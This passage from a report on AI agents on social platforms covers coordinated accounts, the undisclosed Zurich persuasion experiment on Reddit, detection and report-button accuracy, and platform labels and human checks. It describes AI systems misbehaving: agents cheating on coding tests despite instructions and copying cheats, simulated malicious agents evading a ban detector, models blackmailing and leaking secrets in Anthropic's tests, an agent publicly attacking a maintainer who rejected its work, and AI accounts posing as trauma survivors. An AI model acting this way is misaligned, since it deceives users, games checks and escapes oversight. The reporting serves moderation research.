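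Comparing the timing of several accounts gives better evidence of coordination. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in the first ten days, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. That is likely, though a later test of the accounts' wording did not rule out several operators. Speed alone would not be enough evidence, because unrelated programs that answer every new post immediately will often comment at nearly the same time. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that half of all first comments on Moltbook arrived within 55 seconds.

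Ownership records were of limited help in showing how many people controlled the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues matched agents to the X accounts that had vouched for them, found that almost every X account had exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms, but 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography. Li cites security researchers who traced a claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts in Moltbook's exposed database. A rule of one agent per verified owner does little to limit how many agents a person runs if that person can make another X account in a few minutes.

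### Campaigns that people direct

Unlike the iLands emails, the accounts in Portal Kombat, the Russian propaganda network, have a common purpose and hide it. IFTAS says they exist to spread thousands of copies of the same post, so that language models trained on public text absorb pro-Russian material. The posts are meant partly for software, so they can serve their purpose even if no person reads them.

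The network also creates only a handful of accounts a day on any one server, which keeps it below sign-up rate limits. A volunteer who sees three new accounts with bland biographies has little reason to suspect a state-sponsored campaign. Someone who compares servers can recognise the accounts, because their usernames and biographies follow templates. IFTAS keeps a catalogue of these templates and a list of affected servers, and advises administrators to review sign-ups that use temporary email addresses or to require an invitation.

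Existing rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour were written for campaigns like this, and they apply whether the operators use agents, scripts or employees. The same is true of the Russian and Iranian influence operations that OpenAI reported in October 2026. When an AI company bans an operation's accounts, the operation loses one of its tools, but its social media accounts stay open until the platforms act, so AI companies and platforms need to share what they find.

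Counting messages per account fails for both Portal Kombat and iLands. Portal Kombat's operators deliberately spread out their activity, so an investigator has to combine evidence from many servers to find who is responsible. The iLands agents each sent little because each was pursuing its own customers, and even a complete investigation might find no one who planned the combined volume. A platform can ban the people behind Portal Kombat, but for iLands it can only ask the host to change its controls or limit what reaches each recipient.

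### From a forum for agents to a mixed platform

Rates of harm on Moltbook don't apply to platforms where people and agents mix. Most Moltbook agents followed the platform's checklist and wrote for other agents, and almost none objected to anything. On Reddit or Mastodon, people would vote down or report much of the same material, and moderators would remove some of the accounts that posted it. The agents would also differ, since someone who sends an agent to a forum for agents may want it to play a character.

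The timing test works poorly on platforms that humans and agents share. On Moltbook, it separates agents that people prompt from agents that they leave alone. On a shared platform, human users also post at uneven intervals, so an undisclosed agent that posts in bursts would pass as one of them. Very even timing would identify some agents, but a moderator who treated it as proof of an undisclosed agent would also wrongly flag flood-warning bots and a bakery that schedules a post for nine every morning.

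Moltbook also offers little evidence about retaliation. In the Passau study, 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, and a program that classified how comments related to earlier messages found disagreement in only 0.01% of cases. Agents that never return to a conversation have few chances to be refused. By contrast, the agent that attacked Shambaugh had instructions to follow up on replies, and a maintainer had turned it down.

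Other findings depend less on who else uses the platform. A few accounts can produce much of the harm, and ordinary limits on volume will catch them. Agents may respond quickly to a rule in instructions they read at every visit, although X or Mastodon would first need a way to deliver such instructions. Accounts are also short-lived. In the Passau study, 93% of agents with at least five actions had gone silent by two days before the study ended. On a platform with similar turnover, a moderator who takes two weeks to reach a report will often be reviewing an account that its operator has already abandoned.

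## Experiments: hidden agents, threats and the spread of misconduct

The incidents and field studies show what agents did but rarely why, because nobody could repeat them with one thing changed. Experiments allow that comparison, but most use simulated platforms, paid participants or artificial tasks. The main exception was run on Reddit users who did not know they were in an experiment.

### The Zurich experiment

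On r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the person who persuaded them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post replies written by language models, without disclosing that AI wrote them.

The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which software assigned to posts at random. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from the poster's past comments. "Community aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, had a model choose the best, and waited at least 10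 minutes before posting it.

The team replied to 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that the posters had not deleted. Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The margins of error for the first two overlap almost completely, so profiling the posters made no measurable difference. In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, Alpert and Adams (2025) object that the study did not control for deleted posts, trolls or other bots, so some of the users counted as persuaded may have been AI too.

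For moderation, the more important claim is that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. This is limited evidence that nobody suspected AI, because the team could read public replies but not private reports to moderators or to Reddit. Members may also have hesitated to accuse anyone in public. When the moderators announced the experiment, in a statement preserved as AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), they had to reassure members that a comment rule would not stop them from discussing the fake accounts.

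Reddit itself removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and the moderators' statement indicates that it did so before the public announcement. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company did not know about the experiment until it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit therefore probably removed them as ordinary fake accounts. It is unclear exactly when it removed them or how it detected them, but it may well have used information that readers could not see.

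A researcher read every comment before it was posted, so the accounts were not strictly autonomous agents. The experiment shows that people can argue with an AI-written persona without publicly objecting. An unattended agent might do worse, since nobody would catch its odd replies.

Jaidka and Ahmed later analysed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts, in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026). In 42.9% of them, the writer claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma. One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that such claims broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). That rule could cover an account that falsely claims to be a trauma counsellor. It is harder to apply to vaguer appeals to personal experience, which Jaidka and Ahmed found in 64.7% of the comments. It is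 also little use against a hidden agent that says nothing about itself.

### Objections to the ethics

The researchers had not asked the community's users or moderators for permission. The community bans undisclosed AI content, and its moderators said they would have refused. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to the moderators, the ethics commission had approved values-based arguments, but the team switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. Alpert and Adams add that the team's instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

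The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, published by Research Live, quotes the university as saying that the researchers decided "of their own accord" not to publish after the public reaction.

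Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the community could do its work if they didn't. Gilbert's objection applies to any hidden agent, even a polite one. The harm falls on people who never interacted with any of the accounts, so no individual report would describe it.

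The claim that the research needed deception is only partly convincing. In the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent but were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI, and the AI still persuaded them more effectively than human experts did. Consent makes it harder to test whether an unsuspecting community would notice AI accounts, but moderators could agree to such a test and warn members that it would happen sometime during the year.

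### Whether people can recognise AI writing

In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants correctly identified 67.3% of human-written posts but only 43.0% of AI-altered ones. They called the altered posts human about as often as AI (275 times and 276 times), and called the human-written posts human three times as often as AI (144 times and 48 times). People seem to assume a human author unless something makes them doubt it. Asking the model not to sound like AI did not make the altered posts harder to spot.

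These posts started from a person's text, so the test is closer to someone polishing a comment with a chatbot than to an agent choosing what to post. Earlier experiments with text that AI had written from scratch had similar results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six of them, in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions with 50–52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

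Some people are much better at this. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that experienced users could accurately judge whether a person or a model had written an article. The articles were English nonfiction, which gives a reader far more to go on than a two-line reply, and the researchers made no claim about social media. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such tests, accuracy for text ranges from 28% in a study of translations with 20 raters to 100% in a study of poetry with two raters. A moderator could infer very little from a single average about the accuracy of the person who filed a particular report.

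### What a user's report is worth

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a report button. It used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. Through reinforcement learning, which trains software with rewards and penalties, the bots had learned to spread opinions while avoiding an automatic detector. Each day, participants listed the accounts they suspected were bots.

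| Times reported | Accounts | Share that were bots |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 228 | 17% |
| Once | 30 | 47% |
| Twice | 19 | 63% |
| Four times | 7 | 86% |

Accounts with more reports were generally more likely to be bots. But 38 of the 80 bots were never reported, and 35 of the 77 reported accounts belonged to people. Participants didn't improve over the five days, during which nobody told them whether they had been right.

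A single report would be weaker evidence that an account is a bot on most platforms than in this experiment, where bots made up 26% of the accounts. Participants reported 17.5% of the bots and 7.1% of the humans exactly once. If people reported at the same rates on a platform with 50 bots among 1,000 accounts, about nine bots and 67 humans would have one report, so about 12% of the accounts with a single report would be bots. Even that figure may be too high, because only 86 of the 225 human participants were active and the rest gave others little reason to suspect them.

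On the other hand, the participants were paid to look for bots, while real users might report only the accounts they felt sure about. The bots could post, follow and like, but they could not hold conversations, which might have exposed them. The figures are therefore not a reliable estimate of the error rate on Mastodon or X, but they show that mistaken reports can easily outnumber correct ones when bots are uncommon.

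La Gatta and colleagues gave more weight to reports from accurate reporters, which raised the share of flagged accounts that were bots from 57.5% to 67.2%. They calculated each reporter's accuracy from the same experiment, but a platform would have to learn it from earlier cases. Combining reports with automatic detection worked better than using either alone.

A report option for undisclosed agents could therefore help a platform decide which accounts to check, but a report shouldn't be enough to suspend an account. The form would be more useful if it asked what the user had seen. A reviewer can check a post in which the account says it is an AI, or two posts in which it claims incompatible life stories. A comment like "It sounds like ChatGPT" gives the reviewer nothing to verify, since some people write that way, as Kingsbury recognised when approving "mrfr".

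### How cheating spread among agents

A platform also needs to know whether one agent's misconduct affects what others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording each one's design and predictions in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. If a test checks that 2 + 2 equals 5, a correct program fails it. An agent can accept the failure, report the test, or cheat by adding a line that returns 5 for that input. Every agent had instructions not to cheat in this way.

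Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether each had been accepted. The rates below come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from others (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
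| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by an AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Team agents also cheated without an example to copy, with 33% doing so in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Adding the sentence to the instructions of agents working alone had a similar effect, and 30 of 68 cheated. Moltbook agents had also changed their behaviour when one line in their checklist changed, and the experiment makes it more plausible that the line was responsible.

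Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. One agent in each network was set to cheat in every round, and 64 were set to be honest. Among the rest, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later when the honest agents kept quiet, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

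The effect did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. OpenClaw agents also start each session fresh and rely on notes, so a bad habit may fade between sessions unless it is written into their files.

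Cheating also varied by model. About 16,000 of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The experiments also used only coding problems, each with one bad test. Copying a shortcut that helps finish the work is rather different from copying an insult, and nobody has shown that harassment spreads between agents in this way.

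### Whether removing one account would stop it

None of the 17 experiments removed the cheating agent or its code. Vaid lists removing a rejected cheat from the record as a question for future research. But the results give reason to doubt that banning the first offender would be enough, because agents further away could still see its neighbours' copies.

Agents in Vaid's study copied cheats even when a label said the work had been rejected. Many platforms leave a rule-breaking post visible with a warning label, or leave an account's old posts up after freezing it. If agents on these platforms behave similarly, moderators should hide rule-breaking posts from other users as well as sanction the account, while keeping a copy as evidence.

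Timing seems to matter too. When agents could see one cheat and no labels, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A moderator might therefore prevent more copying by answering the first report within an hour than by writing a sterner notice the following week. Upvotes on a social network might signal acceptance, but the study did not test that.

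### Simulated influence campaigns

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of 50 agents, ten of which were instructed to promote the same political candidate and hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. The researchers ran three versions of the simulation, three times each. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met periodically to propose strategies, which a separate agent combined into a plan.

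Agents that knew their teammates directed 96% of their re-shares to one another's posts, and agents that also planned together directed 94%, so knowing the team seems to have been about as effective as also planning together. Planning did help on some measures. Ordinary agents re-shared each campaign post 1.19 times on average when the team had a joint plan, 1.02 times when its members only knew their teammates, and 0.75 times when they had only a shared goal.

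The version with only a shared goal is more interesting for platforms because ten accounts that had never exchanged a message would have looked closely coordinated to an investigator. The agents did not know who their teammates were, yet 82% of their re-shares went to one another, compared with about 18% if they had chosen at random. Their posts were almost as similar to each other as those in the other versions.

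This supports the distinction between coordinated and parallel activity, but makes it harder to apply. One controller had given all ten agents the same goal, so Meta's rule would cover them if they misled people. Agents with different operators and similar goals might leave a similar pattern, as the iLands agents' emails did in a simpler form. Similar posts and mutual re-shares can justify an investigation, but they don't show who gave the instructions.

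The agents in these simulations may have had more than "little instruction". The main text says they received no coordination guidelines, but the appendix says the prompt that named the teammates also added "explicit instructions for coordination". The rise from 82% to 96% may therefore be due as much to the instructions as to the names. All 50 agents ran on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which is much less capable than those available in 2026.

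In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested removal in a simulation with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones that spread misinformation or ran shopping scams. Malicious groups without a leader did more harm than those whose leader assigned tasks. A detector periodically checked the agents and banned those it judged malicious, which reduced the spread of misinformation. But the remaining malicious agents noticed the bans and began to write more like ordinary users, so the detector missed more of them.

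A simulated ban is also more final than a real one, because the removed agents could not register again. The result is consistent with the "Boom Protocol" sign-ups on Mastodon, which changed after each countermeasure, although a person may have been making those changes. Removing one account from a group without a leader stops only that account's posts and may teach the others what to avoid. It makes more sense to collect evidence on the whole group and remove the accounts together, unless one is doing serious harm in the meantime.

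Individual users can contribute little to such an investigation, because each might see only one or two of the accounts, and each account might look harmless. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates influence operations on the messaging app Telegram, describes how detection research has moved from judging single accounts to looking for links between them, such as shared content or nearly simultaneous posts. A report form could let a user list several accounts in one report, so the platform would at least know where to look for links.

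### Models that threaten people

Most laboratory tests of retaliation have studied AI systems that work inside an organisation. In 2025, Anthropic gave models from several companies goals and the freedom to act, then put obstacles in their way. It called the resulting behaviour "agentic misalignment", meaning that a model chooses a harmful action that nobody asked for. According to Anthropic's account, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses as sample text, models from every major provider tested did this at least some of the time. Their actions included blackmail and leaking company secrets. In the blackmail tests, the model could use a threat to prevent something that was about to happen.

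These results show that a model can threaten someone without being told to, which makes it more plausible that the matplotlib agent acted on its own. They don't measure how often agents would do this outside a laboratory, because the researchers designed the situations to put the model's goal in conflict with what people wanted. Few rejected code submissions give an agent a similar opportunity for blackmail. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no real-world cases.

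How to describe the behaviour is also disputable. Anthropic attributed it to "deliberate strategic reasoning", partly because of what the models wrote before acting. But a model's written reasoning can leave out the actual causes of its behaviour, which is why Vaid considers the experiments with labels better evidence than the agents' own explanations. Moderators can act on a threat without settling this.

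In the matplotlib case, as in the tests, a person blocked an agent's task. But the agent went straight to a public attack, whereas blackmail is usually private. If an agent threatens a moderator by email, the platform that banned it may have no record of the message.

Threats are much easier to report than hidden agents because the target can supply the message, its date and the decision that came before it. The extra question about a refusal, which the matplotlib case suggested, would therefore be useful here too, provided the harassment form also accepts evidence from outside the platform.

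## Enforcement records: labels, human checks and report buttons

Reddit, X, LinkedIn and Meta all introduced measures against bots or AI-generated material in 2026. Some concern who or what runs an account, and others concern how a post was made. An undisclosed agent could follow most of the rules on AI-made content and still pass for a person, though press coverage tends to treat all the measures as one crackdown on AI.

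### Labels for accounts and labels for content

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that automated accounts would have to identify themselves, in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways, including programs built with Reddit's developer tools, now carry the label "[App]" (Biometric Update, *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*). Developers can register an app to get the label, and Social Media Today reports that Reddit may restrict or ban bots it detects without the label.

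A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into Reddit gets no label. Huffman called AI-assisted writing annoying but said the company's focus was on having "a real, live human behind the accounts", as quoted in Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The label also doesn't distinguish scripted bots from agents, so a program that posts the weather every morning and an agent that argues with strangers would both be labeled "[App]".

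Facebook's rules mostly concern content. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the platform now limits the reach of realistic AI-generated images and audio if the creator hasn't labelled them. Facebook notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. If a creator repeatedly fails to label such content, Facebook restricts their whole profile or Page. Instagram has similar rules, and since August it has demoted AI-generated influencers whose accounts lack a clear label, according to *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* (Bell, 2026).

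Facebook also has an "AI-generated Page" tag, which describes what the Page publishes, although it looks like an account label. A person might choose and post every picture on a Page with this tag. An agent that writes captions for real photographs of a bakery's cakes would probably not need the tag, even if nobody at the bakery checked the captions.

Text is the main gap in these content rules. According to *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026), TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-generated visuals and audio but exempts captions and scripts. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X has begun testing labels that explain how a creator used AI in a post and why X's system flagged it. Those labels would still apply to posts, while X's separate automation rules apply to accounts.

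Gupta identifies Reddit as the exception among seven platforms because it leaves AI-made content to each community's moderators. But Reddit's rule on automated accounts is one of the clearest. A platform can be lenient about AI writing and strict about hidden bots, or the reverse, so the number of platforms "cracking down on AI" is a poor measure of how many are looking for agents.

### Human checks at Reddit and X

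Reddit also introduced human verification, a check that a person is present behind an account. When Reddit's systems detect something suspicious, such as the speed at which an account posts, Reddit requests verification, at first through Face ID or a passkey (a login credential stored on a device and unlocked with a fingerprint, face or code). An account that fails may face restrictions. Huffman said such checks would be rare and listed "web agents" among the possible triggers.

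X added a similar check in October, described in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026). It also starts with the platform's own detection. The user must then submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID. X plans to add a third method, in which the user waves a hand at the camera.

These checks establish that a person was present at one moment. An agent's operator could record a selfie and then leave the agent to post unattended until the next request. Reddit acknowledges part of this problem, describing a passkey as proof only that "a human probably did something". The checks should work best against agents that nobody is watching and operators with too many accounts to answer every request.

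Human checks might also alert an operator who doesn't know what an agent is doing. Jack Luo found out only later that his agent had opened a dating profile for him. If the dating site had required a face or fingerprint scan, the agent would have had to give up or ask him.

It is unknown whether the checks have reduced undisclosed automation. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, Reddit later said that users saw 20% less spam between January and March 2026 than in the previous three months. But Huffman announced the checks only a week before that period ended, so they can explain very little of the improvement.

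### LinkedIn's slop button

LinkedIn relied more on user reports. On 30 July 2026, it added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on every post, and SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting 'AI slop' after previously encouraging it* (2026) reports that comments would get the option too. Selecting it hides the post from the person who reported it and privately alerts the poster, according to TweakTown's *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' report button for AI-generated posts*. LinkedIn also uses the reports to train its detection models.

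LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). Such a vague label may suit a tool for ranking posts, where the usual result is that fewer people see something dull, but it would be a poor basis for suspending anyone.

The button also can't distinguish agents from people who write with AI. The detection company Pangram classed 40% of long LinkedIn posts as fully AI-generated, and LinkedIn itself offered a tool for rewriting posts with AI, which it removed when it introduced the button. Many of the posts that users report as slop must come from people who used a chatbot for help. An agent that writes short, specific comments might attract no reports.

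Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*, reports that more than a million people clicked the button in its first two weeks. TechSpot instead reports more than a million uses, which could mean far fewer people. Srinivasan said that views of content LinkedIn classes as slop were 40% lower than a few weeks before.

The 40% figure represents a real benefit to readers if the classification is good. It doesn't isolate the button's effect, because LinkedIn changed its detection systems in the same weeks. TechSpot notes that LinkedIn hasn't said whether the amount of AI content is falling, so an agent could be posting just as often to a smaller audience.

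### Which measures let a user report autonomy

Most of the new measures give users no way to report that an agent is running an account. The table includes Bluesky, a social network with 41 million users at the end of 2025, because its report menu has an option for bot accounts.

| Measure | Applies to | Can a user report autonomy with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's [App] label and bot reports | Accounts | In part: a user can report a suspected bot |
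| Bluesky's bot-account option | Accounts | In part: it covers automated inauthentic behaviour |
| X's liveness check | Accounts | No: X's systems start it |
| X's test labels | Posts | No: X's systems apply them |
| LinkedIn's slop button | Posts | No: a user reports how the post reads |
| Facebook's and Instagram's AI labels | Images and audio, and accounts that feature them | No: the labels concern how somebody made the content |

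Reddit and Bluesky come closest to offering a report option for autonomous agents, though on both the same option would also cover scripted bots. A report option probably can't be more precise than that, because a user may have good reason to think software runs an account but can hardly know whether the software chooses its own steps or someone approves each post. A reviewer who needs that distinction would have to ask the operator.

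### What Bluesky counts

Bluesky's 2025 transparency report, published in January 2026, shows that a platform can record a lot without learning anything definite about agents. Bluesky received 9.97 million user reports in 2025 (Bluesky, 2026). It also replaced six broad report categories with 39 specific reasons so that each report could go to moderators who specialise in that kind of abuse.

| What Bluesky counted in 2025 | Number |
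|---|---|
| Reports of spam | 2.49 million |
| Reports of bot accounts | 62,770 |
| Reports of impersonation | 14,680 |
| Accounts removed, all reasons | 2.08 million |
| Permanent removals for ban evasion | 14,659 |
| Accounts removed over suspected influence operations | 3,619 |

Users reported spam about 40 times as often as bot accounts. A bot that posts advertisements fits either category, and most people would probably report it as spam, so the lower count doesn't show that bots were a small problem. Bluesky also changed its categories late in the year and sorted older reports into the new ones as best it could. It describes bot accounts and impersonation as the rest of the "misleading" category after spam, but the three add up to about 2.57 million of the category's 4.36 million reports.

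Adding a report option can produce many reports even if the conduct itself hasn't increased. In November, Bluesky let users report adult content that lacked a label, and it received 83,270 such reports in six weeks. Nothing suggests that people had only just begun posting this material. If a platform added an option to report undisclosed agents, the number of reports in the first few months would mainly reflect how many users had noticed the option.

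Bluesky counts ban evasion separately, so it could track changes from year to year. The count covers everyone who returned after a removal and doesn't separate agents from people. Bluesky notes that its influence-operation count may miss other accounts from the same campaigns, which its ordinary spam systems could have removed without identifying them as part of an operation. Similarly, an agent that a filter removed for repetitive posting wouldn't be identified as an agent.

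The report also covers a year in which OpenClaw appeared only near the end, so it is more useful as a baseline. If Bluesky keeps the 39 reasons and marks cases where a reviewer found an agent, its 2026 and 2027 reports could show a trend.

### What removal totals leave out

Reddit's totals are larger and harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, many before any user has seen them. PPC Land describes these removals as a long-standing operation against bot accounts, so they are not a result of the March scheme.

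At that rate, Reddit would remove 36.5 million accounts a year, but that would not mean 36.5 million separate bots. During the 2023 spam campaign on mastodon.social, registrations reached 900 a minute. In under two hours, a single campaign at that speed could register as many accounts as Reddit removes in a day, without using any AI agents. A hundred careful agents with one account each would make no visible difference to the total.

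Totals can also change meaning when somebody repeats them. *AB 410* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, states that in late 2024 Meta acted against 1.4 billion accounts it had determined to be bots. The analysis cites Meta's figures on fake accounts, which can include accounts people run by hand. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article says LinkedIn blocked billions of automated comments. In the article, Srinivasan gives hundreds of thousands of comment attempts a day, which is at most tens of millions over two months. The figure in the billions is for other automation attempts.

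A rising total might mean more bots, better detection or a lower threshold for removal. Platforms could make the numbers more informative by publishing how many removals they reversed. Bluesky says 267,509 users appealed at least once in 2025 and that a person reviewed every appeal, but its section on appeals doesn't give the number that succeeded. Most decisions do go unchallenged, as Bluesky infers from the low appeal rate, but people also let wrong decisions stand when appealing seems like too much trouble.

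### How a good detector can be wrong half the time

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 2% are undisclosed agents. Its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the humans.

- Agents flagged: 20,000 × 0.95 = 19,000
- Humans flagged: 980,000 × 0.02 = 19,600
- All accounts flagged: 38,600
- Share of flagged accounts that are agents: 19,000 ÷ 38,600, or about 49%

The detector classifies almost 98% of all accounts correctly, yet slightly more than half of the accounts it flags belong to people. As with mistaken user reports, this happens because people far outnumber agents, in this case by 49 to 1.

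The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. In the table, the detector always catches 95% of agents.

| Share of accounts that are agents | Share of humans wrongly flagged | Accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 21,860 | 9% |
| 2% | 2% | 38,600 | 49% |
| 10% | 2% | 113,000 | 84% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 19,980 | 95% |

Reducing mistakes about humans helps more than catching the last few agents. Catching all 20,000 would raise the share only from 49% to about 51%. A platform therefore needs to know its false-positive rate before it decides what should follow a flag. Creative Collaboration's *LinkedIn cracks down on AI slop with 94% detection accuracy* (2026) reports that LinkedIn gave the 94% figure without any data on false positives, so outsiders can't tell from it how many of the posts LinkedIn demotes came from people who write blandly.

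A human check can greatly reduce the number of people wrongly restricted by a platform with a weak detector. Suppose the platform sends a check to all 38,600 flagged accounts, 5% of the humans fail or never complete it, and operators help 40% of the agents pass. The platform would then restrict 980 people and 11,400 agents, so 92% of the restricted accounts would be agents. It would miss 8,600 agents, including the 1,000 that the detector never flagged. Banning every flagged account instead would catch 7,600 more agents but also ban 18,620 more people. These pass rates are invented, but some tradeoff between missing agents and restricting people is hard to avoid.

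### Wrongful bans at Meta

A recent case at Meta illustrates the harm a false positive can do. In March 2026, Camille Hanson learned that Meta had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. She and her husband ran an English-teaching business through the accounts, which had nearly a million followers. Constantin reports that Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review.

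Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta then banned the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until The New York Times took up the case. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

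These cases show that proving one's identity may not be enough if nobody looks at the proof. Someone wrongly flagged as an agent could have the same problem. Neither woman was accused of being an agent, so the cases are not evidence of how well Meta detects agents.

Meta disputes that AI has made its moderation worse. A spokesman said its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts The Times asked about. This is a fair reply to the claim that software must be less accurate than people, but Meta gave no error rate for its staff, so the number of remaining mistakes is unknown. In the worked example, 13% fewer mistakes would still leave about 17,050 people wrongly flagged.

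Constantin describes the appeal that Hanson lost as automated. The Hansons run their business from Portugal, where the Digital Services Act bans purely automated decisions on complaints, so the rejection may have broken EU law if no person took part in it. A safer way to enforce a rule against undisclosed agents would be to first limit an account temporarily, then offer a check or a human review, and delete nothing until that is complete. Bluesky does something similar with suspected spam. In 2025 it put a temporary "needs-review" label on 370,140 accounts to give moderators time to decide.

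### Privacy and accessibility

The main privacy objection to human checks is that a platform may learn who a user is when it only needs to know that the user is human. Reddit ranks its options with this in mind, calling passkeys a good start and speaking well of World ID, which uses biometrics to confirm that a user is human. It considers government identity documents the least secure and least private method, and uses them only where a country's law requires them, citing the UK and Australia.

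The more intrusive methods mostly help limit how many accounts one person can run. One person can create many passkeys, so a passkey does little to stop an operator from running 50 accounts. A biometric service that gives each person a single credential could stop that. But it would be no better than a passkey at showing who writes the posts, because the operator of one hidden agent can pass either check and then leave the agent to post. A platform concerned mainly with undisclosed autonomy would therefore gain little from collecting biometrics.

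A platform could also use selfie videos to identify people. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* explains that the company converts a video selfie into numbers that represent the face, then compares them with the user's profile photos. Meta does this to return accounts to their owners, but on a pseudonymous forum the same comparison could connect a member to an account under their real name. People who use such a forum to discuss their health or sexuality may leave rather than trust a promise that the platform won't make that connection.

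Accessibility gets less attention. Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, tells users to keep their face inside a frame and take off masks, glasses and hats. A blind user may struggle to find the frame, and someone who covers their face for religious reasons may refuse to uncover it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the coloured screens in its version meet web accessibility guidelines, but that claim doesn't cover the requirement that users move their face into an oval.

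X's planned hand wave could help people who object to showing their face, but some people can't raise a hand, and others have no working camera. Offering several methods would reduce the number who fail all of them. The rest need a person they can write to, and a large platform can manage that expense if detection is accurate. In the worked example, accurate detection would mean 980 cases rather than 19,600.

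### The duty to disclose in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure of AI interactions since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets Article 50. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

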